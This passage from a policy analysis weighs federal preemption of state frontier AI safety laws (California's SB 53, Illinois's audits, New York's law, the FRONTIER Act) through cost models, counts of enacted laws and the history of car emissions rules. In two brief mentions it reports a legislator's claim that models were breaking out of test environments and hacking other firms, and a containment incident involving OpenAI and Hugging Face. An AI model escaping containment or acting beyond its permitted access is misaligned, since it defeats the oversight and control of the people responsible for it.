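Supporters add that the voters who choose the strict rule don't pay most of its costs. Richard Epstein and Michael Greve, who edited *Federal Preemption* (2007), made the general case long before states regulated AI. They argued that states are always tempted to benefit their own residents at the expense of producers and consumers elsewhere, and that preemption guards against this. Trump's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes a similar complaint about states that regulate beyond their borders.

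This is also the best justification for a bar that runs one way. In the earlier model, the state duty *s* on a company that sells nationwide is the duty in its strictest state:

*s* = max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*₅₀).

Suppose the strictest state sets its duty at 5 and another sets its duty at 3. If the second state cuts its duty to 0, *s* stays at 5 and nothing changes for firms elsewhere. If it raises its duty to 6, *s* becomes 6 for the whole country. Tightening can therefore impose costs on outsiders but loosening does not, so concern about those costs is no reason to restrict loosening.

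But the argument includes only the costs to firms. If the strictest state cuts its duty from 5 to 3, *s* falls for everyone, and people in the other 49 states lose protection without having had a vote. A model that helped someone release a pathogen or shut down a power grid could hurt people anywhere, not only in the state whose legislature had decided not to require a test.

To weigh the two spillovers, suppose a rule costs the country *C* and prevents expected harm worth *B*. The country gains if *B* > *C*. But one state's residents bear only a share *a* of the cost and receive a share *b* of the benefit, so a legislature that cares only about them will adopt the rule if

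*bB* > *aC*.

When *a* and *b* are equal, the state makes the same choice the country would. When *a* is smaller than *b*, the state regulates too much, which is the case for preemption. With *a* at 2% and *b* at 4%, for example, it will adopt any rule whose national benefit is more than half its national cost. When *a* is larger than *b*, the state regulates too little.

For catastrophic risk, *b* is probably close to a state's share of the population, which is about 12% for California and 4% for Illinois. California's *a* may well be higher than 12%, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there, and much of the cost of slowing them down would fall on Californian workers, shareholders and tax revenue. On this reasoning, California is more likely to regulate too little than too much. Illinois has much less of the industry to lose, so it fits the preemption argument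 better, and it did pass the strictest of the three laws. But one example is weak evidence, and legislators care about more than their residents' finances.

Congress answers to the whole country, so both spillovers are reasons to let it decide. They are much weaker reasons for a bar on state rules that comes with no federal duty, because such a bar leaves no rule whether *B* is ten times *C* or a tenth of it. Its defenders have to believe that hardly any state safety rule is worth its national cost, or that ordinary law is already enough. Cruz takes the second view when he says that "conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI". The White House framework would weaken that safeguard by forbidding states to penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

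Robert Glicksman and Richard Levy made a similar argument about environmental law in *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption by Federal Environmental Regulation* (2008). They argued that a federal minimum is warranted when pollution crosses state lines or states regulate polluters loosely to attract business. They said a ceiling needs a different justification, such as a national market that can't function without uniform product standards. Frontier AI has features of both cases, because a rule about how to train a model resembles a product standard and the danger from a badly controlled model can cross state lines as pollution does.

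### Small firms and the cost of compliance

Another argument is that the fixed cost of complying with many state laws weighs most heavily on small companies. Suppose tracking and following these laws costs $1 million a year for a firm of any size. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 10% for one with $10 million. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The high price of regulating AI* calls this kind of fragmentation "a tax on experimentation". *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the start-up advocacy group Engine, warns that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations.

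The complaint is fair for chatbots. Oregon lets individuals sue over breaches of its chatbot law, and states disagree about how companies should check users' ages. A start-up that runs a tutoring or companionship app has to deal with both.

The burden on small firms is a poor argument against the frontier laws. Their heavier duties apply only to the largest developers, and training a frontier model costs far more than most start-ups could raise. In the announcement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, the Florida Republican Scott Franklin praised the FRONTIER Act for covering only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. The state laws are similarly targeted, so blocking them would give small firms little direct relief. Engine replies that the laws also affect start-ups that build products on frontier models. That is plausible, because a developer can pass on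 its costs or delay a release, but Engine does not estimate how much this costs start-ups.

### How much of a patchwork there is

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state AI bills, though most bills never become law and so place no obligations on companies. O'Bagy, writing for the trade association TechNet, said that more than 1,000 state AI bills were "creating a chaotic patchwork of rules". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 bills and spoke of fifty states going in fifty directions. According to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the legislative tracking firm MultiState, legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, or 12%.

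Most of the enacted laws don't regulate AI companies either. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) categorizes the 136 laws it had found by November 21. Only 26 put specific duties on private companies that build or use AI. Another 65 dealt with deepfakes, 19 regulated only government use, and 26 imposed no duties. MultiState classed only four as broad mandates on developers, including SB 53.

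Other researchers have counted differently. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, reviews three years of state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* covers the same years with a narrower definition. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports the running count kept at New York University.

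| Count | Period | AI laws enacted | Laws affecting private AI developers or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 2025, to November 21 | 136 | 26 |
| Hayden | 2023–2025 | 276 | 33, in 12 states |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 2023–2025 | Only relevant laws counted | 27, in 14 states |
| Brennen | 2025 | 159 | Not separated |
| Brennen | First half of 2026 | 109 | Not separated |

The totals depend on what each researcher counts as an AI law, but the three counts of laws that affect private companies are all in the dozens. Hayden concludes there is no dangerous patchwork, though he would accept a narrow federal preemption clause. The threat of preemption may have led states to pass fewer AI laws. Brennen found that 29 states had enacted AI laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 39 by the same date a year earlier.

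The few frontier laws are also similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared six state bills with the European Union's code of practice, a set of international commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine would have developers write and publish a safety framework, assess a model's risks and reduce them. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while the ones that became law mirror existing industry practice. New York's legislators, for instance, dropped a ban on releasing models that posed too great a risk.

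Apart from Illinois's audits and New York's lack of whistleblower protection, the laws differ on deadlines. New York gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents, while California usually gives them 15 days. But a developer can comply with all three laws by following the strictest on each point, so Cruz's description of state AI rules as "conflicting" doesn't fit these differences well.

CSIS's finding weakens the claim that the frontier laws are expensive, since a state requirement changes little for a company that already writes and publishes a safety framework. It also suggests that a federal standard is achievable, because Congress could start from text the industry already accepts. The finding is less reassuring about safety, because a law that copies current practice makes it harder for companies to backslide but doesn't raise the standard much. CSIS cites a rating by SaferAI,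 a group that assesses developers, in which the best company scored 34% for the maturity of its risk management.

Supporters of preemption can reasonably answer that they worry less about the first three state laws than about the ones that may follow. Illinois has already added audits, and other legislatures could add tests or limits on release that do conflict. The case for acting now depends on how quickly Congress could respond once a real conflict appeared, and its record since 2025 suggests it would be slow.

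### National security and the race with China

Some of the most serious risks from frontier models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, are national security problems. Federal agencies have the classified intelligence and the weapons scientists, and only the federal government can control exports, so no state could test models for these risks or block foreigners' access to models as well. CSIS recounts that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre has agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and that in June 2026 the government blocked foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

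That is a good reason for federal agencies to lead on dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't show that state reporting rules get in their way. A published safety framework could reveal a weakness to an enemy, but the state laws generally let developers redact sensitive material. The federal testing is also voluntary for companies, so blocking state rules without adding federal requirements would leave much of the security work to agreements that developers could decline to renew.

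Competition with China gives the argument its urgency. In June 2026, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as quoted in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*. Cruz compares the United States with Europe in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*. He says the two economies were about the same size in 1993 and the American one is now more than 50% larger. He attributes this to shale energy and to a technology industry that Washington regulated lightly while Europe regulated its own heavily.

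Even if Cruz is right about the cause, his comparison is about how strict the rules are, not which level of government writes them. The EU's AI Act is a single law for 27 countries, so Europe already has the uniformity that American supporters of preemption want. If heavy regulation holds an industry back, a strict federal standard would do so as surely as a strict Californian one.

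## The case for a federal minimum that states may exceed

Supporters of a federal floor also want Congress to put duties on frontier developers, but they would let any state go further. They accept that the strictest state may sometimes set the rule for everyone, so that states can still act if federal regulators get a rule wrong or Congress never writes one.

### Who wants to keep the states involved

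State officials of both parties have defended their power to regulate AI. In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium, partly because it offered nothing to replace the laws it would suspend. The next month, 260 legislators from all 50 states sent a similar letter, and 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the provision. When preemption came up again that November, 36 attorneys general objected that a fast-changing technology needs regulators who can respond quickly. The same week, the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, released a letter defending SB 53 as a law that "helps protect the public without slowing innovation".

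Most of these officials were protecting powers they already had, and a governor who dislikes the moratorium may dislike a federal minimum just as much. Their letters are therefore stronger evidence that they oppose blocking state laws without setting a federal standard than that they support a federal minimum.

Some public-interest groups also opposed the 2026 bills, even though they included federal duties. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the June draft a "disastrous proposal", Gizmodo reported. J.B. Branch, who works on AI policy there, said states had led on AI harms, including those from fraud, discrimination and AI companions, and "Congress is proposing to take those tools away". His complaint looks overstated on the text of the draft, which left state laws on released models alone, but Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks courts would look at what a state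 law does, not just how its drafters framed it. If a company could meet a chatbot safety rule only by retraining its model, a court might well treat that as a rule on development and strike it down.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July bill's bar never expires, "permanently tying the hands of states". It also criticized the bill for letting developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. Other groups were more willing to compromise. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, supported the FRONTIER Act, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

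The three House members who proposed a federal minimum in November 2026 gave somewhat different reasons. Sara Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself" and that companies' models were breaking out of test environments and hacking other firms. In the release from Jacobs's office, Maloy said developers should show "they've done their homework" before a model goes into wide use, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, cited recent incidents and expert warnings as reasons for Congress to act quickly.

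### When the federal rule is wrong

A federal floor guards against rules that are too weak, while a federal ceiling guards against rules that are too strict. Buzbee argues in *Asymmetrical Regulation* that the same principle cannot justify both, because they have very different effects on everyone else who might regulate.

When federal law sets only a minimum, a state legislature can add to it, and so can a court hearing an injured person's lawsuit. These institutions have different incentives and learn different things. A trial, for instance, can bring out evidence that a company never gave its regulator. A federal maximum prevents legislatures and courts from adding requirements, so only the federal rule applies.

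Buzbee then questions whether a single institution, deciding once, can be trusted to get the answer right. Regulators often work from incomplete or outdated information, and the companies they regulate usually know more than they do. Industry can capture an agency, and both agencies and legislatures are slow to revisit old decisions. Under a ceiling, any resulting mistake stands until the institution that made it corrects it, while a floor lets states act sooner. The difference matters most when a risk is poorly understood and changing, because a rule that was sensible when Congress wrote it may not stay sensible for long.

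A little probability shows how much the extra regulators could help. Suppose the federal duty is too weak, and each of *n* states has an independent chance *q* of noticing and passing a stricter rule within a few years. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* is 5% and the 50 states act independently, the chance that at least one acts is 92%. But states are far from independent, because their legislators copy one another's bills and read the same news. If the states behaved like only ten separate regulators, the chance would fall to 40%. A federal ceiling would reduce it to zero. Since developers sell the same model everywhere, one state's rule may be enough to protect people in the others.

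The same arithmetic also reveals the main weakness in the argument. If the federal duty is already right, there may be an equally high chance that some state wrongly decides it is too weak and adds a pointless rule. A floor also does nothing about a federal duty that is too strict, because no state can relax it. Let *p* be the chance that the federal duty is too weak, *L* the loss if it stays that way, and *S* the loss from a needless state rule. If states are equally likely to tighten the rule in both cases, a floor does better than a uniform standard when

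*pL* > (1 − *p*)*S*.

If *p* is 20%, *L* has to be more than four times *S*. People who fear mass casualties from AI will think *L* is far larger than that, but people who mainly fear losing the benefits of AI, or losing ground to China, may not. So the case for a floor depends on a judgment about AI risk as well as on Buzbee's point about institutions.

His worry about outdated rules does fit frontier AI well. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the bill only a month earlier. Amending a pending bill is fairly easy, but if the July text had already been law, Congress would have had to pass another act. Bullock fears that the June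 draft could lock in a 2026 framework that later models make outdated. He expects states to pass laws between 2027 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026, and he considers losing those worse than losing the current ones.

Free-market advocates reply that they want a final answer because it lets companies plan. Federal law can also combine a ceiling with regular updates. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department write detailed rules and revise them without going back to Congress. The department could then have fixed an outdated rule, but it wouldn't have done so if it had lost interest or come to sympathize too much with the companies.

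Floors have a longer track record than ceilings, which Buzbee (2009) notes have been far less common in federal regulation. CSIS describes the states as laboratories of democracy because their AI bills have tried a variety of approaches. But the laws that passed are much more alike than the bills, so for now Illinois's audit requirement is the main experiment that a ceiling would end.

### State laws as pressure on Congress

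Hills (2007), in *Against Preemption*, asks what makes Congress set a standard at all, whereas Buzbee's argument is about what happens afterward. His premise is that Congress tends to avoid divisive questions because it represents a large and varied country. Its members often prefer to leave controversies to agencies and concentrate on helping their constituents.

State politicians can make Congress deal with a question it would rather ignore by regulating businesses, which then ask Congress for a federal law that overrides the states. Hills thinks this works because businesses have a steadier incentive to seek preemption than anyone has to resist it. If the law leaves states free to regulate by default, businesses, as the better-organized side, have to ask for a change. Their opponents tend to fight through publicity rather than congressional procedure, so the argument takes place in public.

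Hills argued that courts should not read preemption into ambiguous statutes, and he deliberately left aside whether the state laws were any good. But his reasoning extends easily to a moratorium. Suppose a developer spends one unit of money complying with each point of duty, and one more unit overall keeping track of different state laws. With a state duty of 5, it spends 6. A federal duty of 4 that displaced state law would save it 2, giving it a reason to ask Congress for one. Under a moratorium it spends nothing, so the same federal duty would cost it 4. A company that wanted a national standard before the moratorium could therefore sensibly oppose one once the moratorium was in place.

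Car emissions are a good historical test. Elliott, Ackerman and Millian (1985), in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution*, asked how Congress came to regulate pollution in the 1960s, when environmental groups were still too weak to win such laws on their own. California had passed a car emissions statute in 1960 and required exhaust controls on 1966 models, and other states were considering rules. Carmakers had resisted federal standards, but in 1965 they accepted them as better than a different rule in each state. Congress passed a federal law that year, and the first national standards, for 1968 models, closely followed California's. Congress did not expressly bar other states from setting standards until 1967, when it made an exception for California.

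The sequence is what Hills would predict, and the federal duty came before the bar. But it is only one case, and Elliott and his colleagues explained the much tougher Clean Air Act of 1970 differently, saying that voters by then cared about pollution and that President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie were competing for the credit. Both state laws and public concern can therefore get Congress to act.

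The House bills of 2026 are a second test. In the first half of 2025, no state had enacted a frontier law. Obernolte supported the moratorium then, according to Bullock, and OpenAI wanted relief from state bills. By June 2026, California and New York had enacted frontier laws and Illinois was close to doing so. OpenAI's plan that month, as summarized by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), was to codify the state laws and then preempt the states. Obernolte and Trahan's draft appeared the same week, and Bullock found that some of its transparency duties were "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53. The FRONTIER Act followed, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte said one purpose of the Act was to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations."

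This also fits Hills's account, but there are other explanations. Obernolte needed a Democratic partner, and Trahan said Mythos had motivated her. The government's alarm about that model might have put federal duties on the agenda even without state laws. The states more clearly supplied much of the text, and their laws had already accustomed the industry to complying with it. Hills also predicts only that Congress will take up the question, not that it will settle it, and Congress has so far passed none of these bills.

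Hills's argument supports a federal floor less than advocates of one might like. Businesses go to Congress because they hope to get rid of the state rules. In the example above, the developer would have no reason to ask for a federal floor of 4, because it would still be paying 6. If Congress announced that it would only ever pass floors, much of the pressure Hills describes would disappear. His reasoning better supports leaving states free until Congress acts, and perhaps then trading some preemption for real federal duties.

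A supporter of floors can answer that the pressure has to continue after the first federal law. If the federal rule falls behind, new state laws can lead companies to ask Congress to update it. Once companies have a permanent bar on state rules, they have little reason to ask.

### When one state sets the rule for everyone

The most common objection is that a federal minimum lets the strictest state set the rules for the whole country. Law & Liberty's *Immigration and Preemption* makes the general complaint that American law leaves interstate firms under "the strictest among one-plus-fifty regulators". This complaint is particularly strong for frontier models, because developers can't easily vary them by state.

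One contributor to the Center for Progressive Reform, a network of scholars who favor strong regulation, accepts that federal minimums reduce uniformity somewhat but thinks the added protection is well worth it. Another contributor would allow preemption in rare cases, mainly where states impose conflicting physical requirements or where different rules would destroy large economies of scale.

By that second test, state rules on training are a concern, but rules on reports or published safety frameworks are not. A sensible federal minimum might therefore let states require information and checks but limit their power to dictate how developers train models. Supporters who reject any such limit have to explain what Congress should do if two large states demand incompatible training methods.

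Congress could wait for such a conflict and then override the particular state rule. That is slow, but a developer facing an impossible demand would have the money and motive to press Congress to act quickly. People who lose protection under a federal ceiling are usually more numerous and less organized, and many won't know they have lost it until an accident happens.

### What states lack the capacity to do

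Bullock makes a good case that states cannot run a demanding oversight system by themselves. The Illinois law requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but gives no state agency explicit power to define them. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors may compete to give their clients the least trouble. California has a similar problem with disclosures. Bullock says xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory, general safety framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. New York's financial regulator can write some rules, but he doubts it could supervise Californian software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

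Part of the federal advantage is still only planned. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI centre, whose current budget is $15 million. Bullock also points out that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of concerns about AI safety, so even a capable centre might do little under his leadership.

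Limited state capacity justifies adding federal duties but not removing state ones. Under a federal floor, the Commerce Department could write detailed audit rules while Illinois kept its own requirement as a backup. The better argument for a ceiling is that a state without technical staff may write a bad rule and be unable to tell that it is bad.

Environmental law suggests that states can also contribute expertise. Dwyer explains in *The Role of State Law in an Era of Federal Preemption* that Congress shares authority over pollution largely because it needs the states' technical staff and has to fit rules to local conditions. These reasons apply only partly to AI. Pollution comes from thousands of factories that inspectors have to visit, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a model is the same in Ohio as in Nevada. California has the best claim to a special role,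 since most of those companies are there and it could recruit people who understand their work.

### Duties that pile up

A floor can also multiply paperwork without making anyone safer. In the model, a developer has to meet only the strictest duty, max(*f*, *s*), but its paperwork is closer to the sum of what every government requires. If Congress and four states each require a separate report of the same accident, the developer writes five, and regulators probably learn very little from the fifth. Writing the reports may also occupy the people who should be containing the accident.

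Outright contradictions are a smaller problem. If a state required something that federal law forbade, federal law would override the requirement under the ordinary rule on impossibility, even with a federal floor in place. A floor would not resolve a contradiction between two states' laws, but the three frontier laws don't contradict one another.

Governments can reduce the duplication by accepting each other's reports. SB 53 already allows this for safety incidents. California's emergency services office may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then comply with California law by following the federal rule, even if California receives no report. The provision does not cover safety frameworks, though one carefully written framework could satisfy all three states.

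## The case for displacing only the state rules that a federal duty replaces

Matched displacement would extend the idea behind California's rule on equivalent incident reports. Federal law would bar state rules only on subjects where a federal duty replaces them, and states could still regulate everything else.

In a July 2026 essay on the June draft, Charlie Bullock argues that "one-to-one preemption" for AI would be "a very reasonable compromise". Congress would replace state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk with robust federal duties for developers on the same three subjects.

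*AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) had earlier drawn the principle from the history of other technologies. Cities and then states regulated electric power for decades. After courts struck down state rules on electricity sold across state lines, Congress passed the Federal Power Act of 1935, which left local sales to the states. The 1978 airline law barred states from regulating fares and routes but left in place their laws on damaged luggage and airport zoning. The bar on state requirements for medical devices is much broader, but so is the federal system that regulates those devices. In Bullock's account, Congress has always decided how to regulate a subject before preempting state rules on it.

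The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise finds that Congress has typically replaced the state laws it preempted with a substantive federal rule. It adds that the Supreme Court requires preemption to rest on a federal scheme that regulates private actors. That seems too strong, since the airline law survives on the theory that it gives airlines a right to be free of state price rules. Limiting preemption to state rules that a federal duty replaces is easier to defend as good practice than as a constitutional requirement.

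A federal duty can cover the same subject as a state duty and be much weaker. If a token federal duty of 1 replaced a state duty of 5, protection would fall by 4 in the earlier model, but the sponsors could still say the two duties matched. Bullock's proposal therefore needs the word "robust". The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, similarly wants any preemption to come with "meaningful and enforceable federal protections".

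Supporters of broader preemption can object that states would move on to other subjects. If Congress took over disclosure, a legislature could turn to testing or licensing, and companies would face a new patchwork of state rules. Bullock accepts that some bad state laws would take effect. He replies that Congress would learn from them what to preempt next, just as Colorado's AI law built support for federal preemption before it took effect.

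### Why Bullock opposed the June draft

Bullock considered the June draft's federal duties the best anyone had proposed, but he judged the draft "net-negative" because it would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so he had to guess from similar statutes how courts would read it.

The CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on commercial email, preempts state laws that "expressly" regulate such email. A court applying that word looks at the text of the state law. Bullock thinks "specifically" is broader and could lead courts to ask what a law does in practice. His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, but California had forbidden them to sell meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court held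 that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" and struck it down, because otherwise a state could impose any rule on them by calling it a ban on sales.

By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid the June draft by letting companies release only models trained in a certain way. Bullock conceded that the meat statute's bar was broader than the draft's, but he still expected the draft to block Colorado's rules on automated decisions, a Texas law against building AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps Idaho's law on chatbots and children.

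*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply on Substack, objects that Bullock kept writing "AI development" where the draft says "model" development. The draft defines a model as a set of numerical weights. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, but huge numbers of people build products with them. The draft expressly preserves state laws on those products. A chatbot company can comply with Idaho's law by adding filters, warnings and crisis referrals, without retraining a model.

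The reply is convincing about Idaho and probably about most of Colorado's law. Both writers also agree that the draft would block the three frontier laws and at least part of California's law on training data, so they disagree less about existing law than their language suggests. But Bullock cared more about laws that states had yet to pass. A state might, for example, require developers to train their models to refuse requests for help with pathogens. That rule would clearly regulate model development, and the draft contained no equivalent federal duty. The draft barred states from regulating all of model development in exchange for federal duties on only parts of it.

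Bullock suggested a clarifying amendment, which would have been worth having even if his critic was right. Just Security warns that courts may interpret any new preemption language in ways legislators did not expect.

### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The July bill replaced the phrase with a list. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says section 9 "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies", and the bill does impose federal duties in each of the three areas it closes to the states.

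The change won over some critics. Public Knowledge opposed the June draft for blocking even light state transparency rules but supported the bill after the sponsors narrowed its preemption, according to *ICYMI* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Bullock still saw flaws but called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in the office's collection of endorsements, *What They're Saying*.

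The list's omissions also do some good. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. But the list omits whistleblowing too, so whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would remain in force.

The federal duties and the bar on state rules match less closely in whom they cover. As the Foundation for American Innovation notes, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents. Heavier duties would depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers in the top tier would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor with a federal license. But the bar on state rules protects every "artificial intelligence developer", which the U.S. House bill defines as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model,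 whatever its size.

| Developer | Federal duties | Subjects closed to new state duties |
|---|---|---|
| No frontier model | None | Incident reports; disclosure and audits only on a broad reading |
| Frontier developer: a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; incident reports | All three |
| Large: also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | The above, plus a published safety framework, a yearly audit of compliance with it, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | All three |
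| Very large: also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | The above, plus continuing IVO review of whether the safeguards are adequate | All three |

The first row is less alarming than the definition of a developer suggests. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models, and its bars on state disclosure and audit rules refer to that risk, so a court would probably let a state require safety disclosures for a smaller model. The incident-reporting clause lacks this limit and gives the most support to ARI's worry that courts might apply the bar to laws protecting patients and consumers.

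The second row leaves a gap, because a frontier developer that has spent $900 million has no federal duty to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor, and no state could impose one. Even a large developer needs only a compliance audit, which checks whether it follows its own framework. It can pass easily if the framework is weak, and no state could require the more thorough review that the top tier faces.

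The federal tiers also differ from the $500 million annual revenue threshold in the state laws. A young laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending over three years would have to publish a federal framework but would not be subject to the heavier state duties. An established company that earns $2 billion a year but has spent only $600 million on AI would be subject to those state duties but would not have to publish a federal framework. If "new" in section 9 refers to content, that company would no longer have to publish a framework under either state or federal law.

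Some supporters of the bill consider such gaps desirable. In his endorsement, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised it for focusing on a handful of companies and leaving "the rest of the ecosystem alone". Bullock's principle also allows such gaps if Congress has specifically decided that nobody should regulate a narrow, well-understood area. The July text contains no statement that Congress has made such a decision about mid-sized frontier developers. If the sponsors intend one, they should say so and defend it.

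### How long the federal duties would take to start

ARI's president, Brad Carson, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the market for outside assessors will take years to set up, while the bar on states would apply immediately. The bill's text supports his objection. Section 9 has no start date, and a federal statute without one takes effect on the day it becomes law, whereas many of the federal duties start later.

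The dates in the timeline below would apply if the July text became law on July 1, 2027, and the Commerce Department licensed its first IVO a year later. The second date is a guess, because the bill sets no deadline for the first license.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | The bar on state rules begins, as does the federal duty to publish a report with each new model |
| December 28, 2027 | The 180-day deadline arrives for rules on safety frameworks and IVO licenses, and for a federal channel to receive incident reports |
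| July 1, 2028 | Large developers must have published a framework and hired a compliance auditor; Commerce licenses its first IVO |
| July 1, 2029 | Very large developers must have hired an IVO |
| January 1, 2030 | The first IVO report is due at the latest |

On these dates, states could not add outside reviews during the two and a half years before the main federal review had to produce anything. If Commerce never licensed an IVO, the duty to hire one would never begin. The bill would have Congress's auditors report each year on how many IVOs exist, so legislators would at least know if there were none.

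Even the 180-day deadlines look optimistic. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes the new Under Secretary's office only through a line in the definitions. The bill authorizes no budget or special hiring powers for the office and gives it very limited power to charge fees. Someone would have to set up the office and recruit its staff while writing several sets of technical rules.

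If "new" refers to when a state law was passed, the existing state laws would cover the delay. If it refers to a law's content, developers could be free of the state framework requirements a year before the federal requirement began.

Supporters can fairly reply that the country would still have some protection in the meantime. The Commerce Secretary's power to suspend a dangerous model would start at once, and the leading companies already publish frameworks. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued in the endorsements that federal third-party evaluation is a good way to build capacity fast. But even the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which called the bill a step in the right direction, asked the bill's sponsors not to preempt state laws until the federal replacements are ready.

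### Whether the match would last

The match could also weaken after enactment, because the Under Secretary may raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them. The office must consider at least every two years whether "an increase is warranted". If the spending threshold for large developers rose from $1 billion to $3 billion, a company that had spent $2 billion would no longer need a framework or a yearly audit. States still could not require either, because the bar on state rules does not depend on the thresholds.

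Allowing increases in the threshold makes sense because more ordinary models will pass 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper, and a fixed threshold would eventually burden companies that pose little danger. But better training methods can also produce a dangerous model with less computing power, which would be a reason to lower the threshold. The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider such advances but leaves any reduction to Congress, so the Under Secretary can narrow federal coverage but not widen it.

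Enforcement could weaken too. The bill lets state attorneys general sue over breaches of the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. This is a safeguard if a federal administration has little interest in enforcement. But the attorneys general must first opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, developers could argue that no state had validly opted in. Even states that did opt in could enforce only the duties that remain.

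In the endorsements, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, partly answered ARI's complaint about the missing sunset. He said that freezing rules won't work for a technology that moves faster than the law, and that competing verifiers can keep up better. The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's license if new technology makes its methods obsolete. That should help keep reviews current for the very large developers, but it does nothing for companies outside that tier.

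### Four repairs and their costs

AVERI's request suggests the simplest repair. Congress could delay the bar on each subject until the federal duty on that subject is in force, much as it did for railroad safety. Companies would then have a reason to help Commerce finish its rules. But they would have to comply with state law for an uncertain period, and Commerce could start the bar early by issuing a rule that requires almost nothing. Congress could guard against that by letting states challenge the rule's adequacy in court. The same clause could limit the bar to developers who owe the federal duty, which would close the gaps in scope and keep the bar in line with the thresholds.

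Another fix would return power to the states if the federal duty were later repealed or went unenforced. Non-enforcement is harder to define than repeal, because an agency can always say that it is investigating or has other priorities. A workable clause would therefore need a test that an outsider could check, such as whether any licensed IVO was available two years after enactment. Even then, companies would have to keep track of state laws that might come back into force, and an administration that wanted to keep the states out could do just enough to pass the test.

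A sunset avoids such arguments. The June draft set one at three years. Bullock has suggested two, noting that three years before he wrote, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. Two years would be awkwardly short for the July bill, because on the timeline above the bar would expire on July 1, 2029, the deadline for the largest developers to hire an IVO. A three-year bar would last only six months beyond the first IVO report, so Congress would have little evidence when deciding whether to renew it. Auditors might also hesitate to invest in a system that could soon end. Congress could reduce both problems by starting the sunset period when the federal duties begin and letting only the bar expire, though companies would then have to plan for the return of state rules on top of federal ones.

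The last option is a waiver, which would let a state apply for permission to keep or adopt a stricter rule. States could still experiment to some extent, and federal officials could refuse rules that conflict or serve no purpose. But the officials deciding the application might be the ones whose weak rule led the state to apply, so Congress would need to limit the grounds for refusal and set a deadline for an answer. Each waiver would also reduce the uniformity that companies had sought from Congress, and if a waiver covered how developers train their models, one state's rule could again become the rule for the whole country.

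## Can a national market work with two sets of rules? The evidence from car emissions

American carmakers have worked under two sets of emission rules, one federal and one Californian, since the late 1960s. Cars are therefore the best available test of the claim that a product sold nationwide needs a single rule. The competing claim is that a national market can work with a federal rule and one stricter rule, as long as nobody can add a third.

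Fifty different sets of state emissions rules looked unworkable even in 1965. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) quotes James Quigley, a federal health official, on what a carmaker would face if Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania each wrote its own rules: "You would go out of your mind". In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own standards, with an exception for California. That provision is now section 209 of the Clean Air Act.

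### How the Clean Air Act arrives at two standards

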